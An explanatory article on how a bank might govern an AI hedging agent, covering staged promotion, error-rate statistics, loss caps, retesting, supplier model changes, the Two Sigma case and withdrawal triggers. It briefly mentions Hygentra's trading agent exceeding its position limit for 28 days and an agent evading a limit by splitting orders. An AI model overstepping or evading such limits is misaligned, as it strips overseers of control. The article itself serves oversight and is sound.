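When an agent starts trading alone, EU rules require preset limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses. The FCA found that firms released algorithms slowly, sent small pilot trades and examined them closely. The bank should then widen one limit at a time. If it raised the daily limit from 50 contracts to 250 and added Italian government bond futures in the same week, it would not know which change had caused a rise in trading costs.

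*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that organisations set minimum standards of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real work, and raise them as it becomes more autonomous. The bank could, for example, run the agent ten times on each historical case and let it send orders only if it chooses the same number of contracts in all ten runs.

### Who should decide on the next stage?

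The risk function should decide when the hedging agent moves up a stage, using evidence that the desk helps to collect. The desk gains from each promotion because its traders can handle more business, while the shareholders bear most of a large loss. If the desk chooses when a trial ends, it can also influence the evidence by stopping after a good month. In the EU, senior management can give the risk function this authority by designating a risk manager to authorise the agent.

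Risk managers have the opposite bias. They may be blamed if an agent they promoted loses money, but not for the profit the bank misses by keeping the agent in shadow mode for another year. The desk and the risk manager should therefore agree on the length of the trial and the pass mark before the trial starts. If the agent passes and the risk manager still refuses to promote it, she should have to give her reasons to a senior manager. When the agent works for the risk function, a senior manager outside that function should decide whether to promote it.

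### How many clean trials are enough?

If an agent has a probability p of making a serious error in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is the rule used earlier to decide when a new product has had enough trades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and stated it for samples of more than 30.

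To show that the hedging agent makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 hedges, the bank would need

3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 clean trials.

At ten hedges a day, that would take 3,000 trading days, or about 12 years. If the agent made one serious error, the bank would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

Even that error rate may be too high for a busy agent. At 200 orders a day, or about 50,000 a year, it would make about five serious errors a year. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can behave safely in a small test and fail when it answers far more requests. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour, then use the highest probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many requests. A bank could do something similar by running each test case hundreds of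 times and looking for those that occasionally go wrong. The accuracy of the forecast would still depend on how closely the test cases resembled real trades.

A tester can also misuse the 3/n rule by waiting for a lucky run. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one trade out of 200 on average. It has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 600 trades without one. But if the desk restarts the count after every error without fixing anything, the agent will reach 600 clean trades in a row after about 3,850 trades on average. The desk could then present the last 600 as proof that the error rate is below 0.5 per cent.

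In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next task will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and provide a bound on that chance that stays valid however often the tester checks it. Their method builds on the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 1,000 hedges had revealed nine kinds of failure, four of them only once, the chance of a new kind on the next hedge would be about 4 ÷ 1,000, or 0.4 per cent. The estimate doesn't measure how much a new kind of failure would cost the bank, which might be EUR 20 or EUR 20 million. The method also assumes the test tasks are independent of one another.

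### Why trades are not independent trials

An agent's trades on the same day share a model, a set of instructions, a data feed and a market. If the agent places 200 orders on Monday and the feed works, all of them may be correct for the same reason, so the bank learns less than it would from 200 unrelated tests.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

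where m is the number of trades in each day's group and r is the correlation between their errors. With 30,000 clean trades, 200 a day and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 1,435. The upper bound on the error rate rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 480. If every serious error comes from a fault that affects a whole day, the bank has only 150 trials, one for each day. It can then conclude that such faults occur on fewer than 2 per cent of days, which still allows five bad days a year.

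A long trial in calm markets can also understate how often an agent makes serious errors. Suppose an agent makes one serious error in 100,000 trades on ordinary days but one in 100 on stressed days, and that 2 per cent of days are stressed. Its overall rate is about one in 4,800, roughly 20 times as high as a calm trial would suggest. Historical tests can include past crises, but past prices can't react to the agent's orders, and future crises may differ from past ones.

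The EU also requires firms to test each year whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades in the previous six months. Passing shows that a system has enough capacity, but not that it makes good trading decisions, because it could pass while processing thousands of bad orders.

### Capping the loss

Since a bank can't prove that the agent will never make a terrible error, it has to decide how much it could bear to lose if the agent did. Suppose the risk function will accept a loss of EUR 50,000 from a malfunction. Each futures contract gains or loses about EUR 50 when yields move by one basis point. If yields could move 20 basis points before somebody closed the position, the most the agent should be able to trade is

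EUR 50,000 ÷ (EUR 50 × 20) = 50 contracts.

That is enough to hedge about EUR 5.6 million of the bond in the running example. The 224-contract hedge would still need a trader's approval. Raising the limit to 250 contracts would let the agent place that hedge alone, but the bank could then lose EUR 250,000 on the same move. The risk manager has to judge whether the bank would accept that loss to save the trader's time. She can do so without knowing whether the agent's error rate is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

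A limit on contracts doesn't cap the loss completely. If yields moved 40 basis points before anyone could trade, the loss would double. The limit should also be tested to make sure it works, since Hygentra went 13 days without stop-losses. But the risk function can check a limit every day, whereas a trial of 30,000 hedges would take years.

### What should restart testing?

Evidence about an agent applies to the version the bank tested. ESMA's list of changes that should make firms consider retesting includes changes to the controls around an algorithm, such as its thresholds, alerts or kill switch, as well as changes to the algorithm itself. A bank doesn't have to begin again after every edit, because EU rules allow the depth of a review to depend on the size of the change. It could set out in advance where each kind of change sends the agent:

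| Change | Example | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's newest model | Historical tests, then shadow mode |
| Instructions | Hedge more cautiously before central bank meetings | Historical tests, then small limits |
| Tool | The agent can now cancel orders as well as send them | Historical tests, then approval |
| Data source | A new supplier of bond durations | Shadow mode, comparing both suppliers' figures |
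| Market | Italian government bond futures | Historical tests in that market, then every later stage |

Many firms in the FCA's review already treated new markets this strictly. They gave algorithms used for years elsewhere the same review as new ones. Some also checked whether staff had wrongly classified material changes as minor.

The bank should compare the old and new versions of a model case by case as well as on average. Both might get ten of 3,000 historical hedges wrong, but the old model's errors could all be small rounding mistakes, while one of the new model's could be buying futures instead of selling them.

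### When the supplier changes the model

Many agents send their requests to a language model that another company runs. The supplier may update or retire that model, or change the instructions around it, without any change to the bank's own code.

A new version of a model can behave quite differently from the last. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. When OpenAI replaced an earlier model with GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Rates also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between models, although updates to the models' system prompts may explain some of that. The study did not cover trading, but its findings are a good reason to monitor an agent even when nobody has announced a change.

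The bank can ask its supplier for a fixed, dated version of the model and for notice before that version is retired. It should run the replacement in shadow mode while the old version is still available. If the supplier can't offer a fixed version, the agent should stay at a stage, such as proposing trades, where an unexpected change could do little harm.

The bank can also look for unannounced changes by giving the agent the same 200 test cases every morning. If a change affected 2 per cent of such cases, the chance that at least one of the 200 would reveal it is

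1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98 per cent.

Language models sometimes answer the same question differently even when the model hasn't been updated, so the bank first has to measure how much the answers normally vary. If they vary much more than usual, software should make the agent's actions require approval again until someone finds out why.

The supplier's tests are not enough, because the bank remains responsible for the agent. In the FCA's review, firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some had a limited understanding of how the algorithms were developed.

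### Two Sigma's live models

Changes made inside a firm can be just as hard to notice. Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, uses computer models to predict securities prices and decide what to trade for its clients. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), model developer Jian Wu secretly changed at least 14 of these models between November 2021 and August 2023.

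The SEC alleges that Wu told the firm his models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. He allegedly earned millions of dollars in incentive pay as a result. The changes cost some clients at least US$165 million, which the firm repaid. Prosecutors brought criminal charges at the same time and described Wu as a fugitive, according to Foley's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

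Copied forecasts are dangerous because they make a portfolio less diverse than it looks. Suppose two unrelated strategies each gain or lose about EUR 1 million on a typical day. Together they gain or lose about

√(1² + 1²) = EUR 1.41 million,

because their results partly cancel out. If one secretly copies the other, the figure is EUR 2 million. The firm is taking 41 per cent more risk, although nobody has changed the size of either strategy.

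Two Sigma itself had already agreed in January 2025 to pay US$90 million to settle SEC charges, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower rules. The SEC found that model developers could edit a database of settings for live models, so they could change how an approved model traded without a new approval. Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not deal with it until August 2023. The firm therefore had 32 months to remove the developers' access before Wu allegedly began to misuse it.

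The case strongly supports separating the right to build an agent from the right to change it once it is live. EU rules require a record of each material change, including who made it and who approved it, but these records help only if people can't make a change without creating one. A bank could have software compare the live agent with the approved version every few minutes and stop the agent if anything differs. For an AI agent, the comparison should cover its instructions, tools, permissions, model version and stored notes.

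### Does authority pass to systems by inertia?

*When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion post on the CFA Institute's blog, argues that authority moves from people to systems "not by design, but by inertia". Staff widen a limit to avoid frequent overrides and never tighten it again. They use a system for new tasks because it seems to work, and they rely on dashboards in place of serious questioning.

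The post presents Two Sigma as a textbook case, but the facts only partly support its argument. It says that the researcher, Wu, changed live models for nearly four years, while the SEC alleges 21 months. The firm failed to fix a known weakness for more than four years. The authority also went to a person, since Wu could decide how the models traded without anyone's consent. Two Sigma is good evidence that firms leave dangerous permissions in place through inertia, but not that those permissions pass to machines.

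Other cases support the claim more directly. Users of file-handling agents switched off approval prompts to avoid interruptions, and one of Hygentra's trading agents exceeded its five-position limit for 28 days. No one has measured how often trading firms let an agent's authority grow this way, so inertia is a plausible risk rather than an established trend.

A series of small, reasonable decisions can produce the same result. If a risk manager raises a 50-contract limit by 10 per cent every quarter, it will reach 107 contracts after two years, even though she might have refused to double it in one step.

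A firm can counter this by giving each permission an end date. If nobody renews the 250-contract limit by 30 June, it returns to 50. The person who renews it should see how often the agent came close to its limits and how often people overrode it, two of the measures the CFA Institute post recommends for investment committees. The end date shouldn't fall just before a central bank meeting or another busy day, when a sudden cut could leave bonds unhedged. Renewals can also become routine, so it helps if someone new occasionally reviews the evidence.

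### When should an agent lose authority?

Before an agent starts work, the bank should write down the triggers for withdrawing its authority, because they are hard to agree on while the agent is making money. Withdrawal can mean moving the agent down one stage instead of switching it off.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A hard limit blocks one of the agent's orders | Approval for every order until someone finds the cause |
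| The agent tries to get round a limit, for instance by splitting an order | Suspension |
| The month's errors exceed a preset number | A review, then smaller limits |
| Staff can't work out from the logs why the agent acted | Approval for every order |
| Prices move further than in any of the tests | Smaller limits, with traders taking the largest orders |
| The live agent differs from the approved version | Suspension |

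A blocked order counts as a breach even though it cost nothing, since it would have gone through if the limit had failed. To explain a trade, staff need to find the prices, messages and instructions the agent had received and check whether they justify the trade, instead of relying on the agent's account.

Gradual drift is harder to detect than a breach because error counts vary by chance. An agent that sends 600 orders a month with an error rate of 0.5 per cent makes three errors in an average month. It will make eight or more in only about 1 per cent of months, so eight is strong evidence that something has changed. But if the error rate doubled, the agent would reach eight in only about a quarter of months. A trigger of six would detect the doubling in 55 per cent of months, but it would also raise a false alarm in about 8 per cent of normal ones. The bank could start a review at six and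 cut the agent's limits at eight.

### Can people still take over?

Withdrawing authority works only if somebody else can do the job. Suppose an agent handles 200 small orders a day, and a trader needs six minutes for each. Without the agent, the orders would take 20 hours a day, or the time of two and a half traders. If the desk can spare only one, he can handle 80 orders and the other 120 must wait. A risk manager who knows this will hesitate to suspend the agent, even when she has good reason to.

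People may also lose the skill they need. The best evidence comes from medicine and aviation, not from trading floors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain some of the fall.

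*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator study of 16 airline pilots. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments. If traders are similar, they will still know how to enter an order after a year of using an agent, but may be slower to notice a wrong duration or a missing hedge.

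Handing control back to a person is most dangerous when the automation stops because something else has gone wrong. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings, and they did not recover from the stall that followed. According to the 2012 report by France's air accident investigators, the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. A trading agent could likewise stop because its prices have become unreliable, leaving a trader with the same bad prices and an unfamiliar position.

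EU rules require firms to keep the skills of their algorithmic trading staff up to date and to evaluate those skills regularly. A desk could do this by working without the agent for one day a month. If each of those days took 20 hours of traders' time at EUR 120 an hour, it would cost EUR 2,400, or EUR 28,800 a year. The desk would also learn how many orders its traders can handle on their own, and the bank could consider that number when setting the agent's limits.

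The desk should practise interrupted trades too. In one exercise, the agent could stop without warning after selling 140 of the 224 futures, while one price feed shows old data. The trader would have to use the exchange's records, rather than the agent's summary, to find out that 84 contracts remain, cancel any open orders and decide whether to sell the rest at once.
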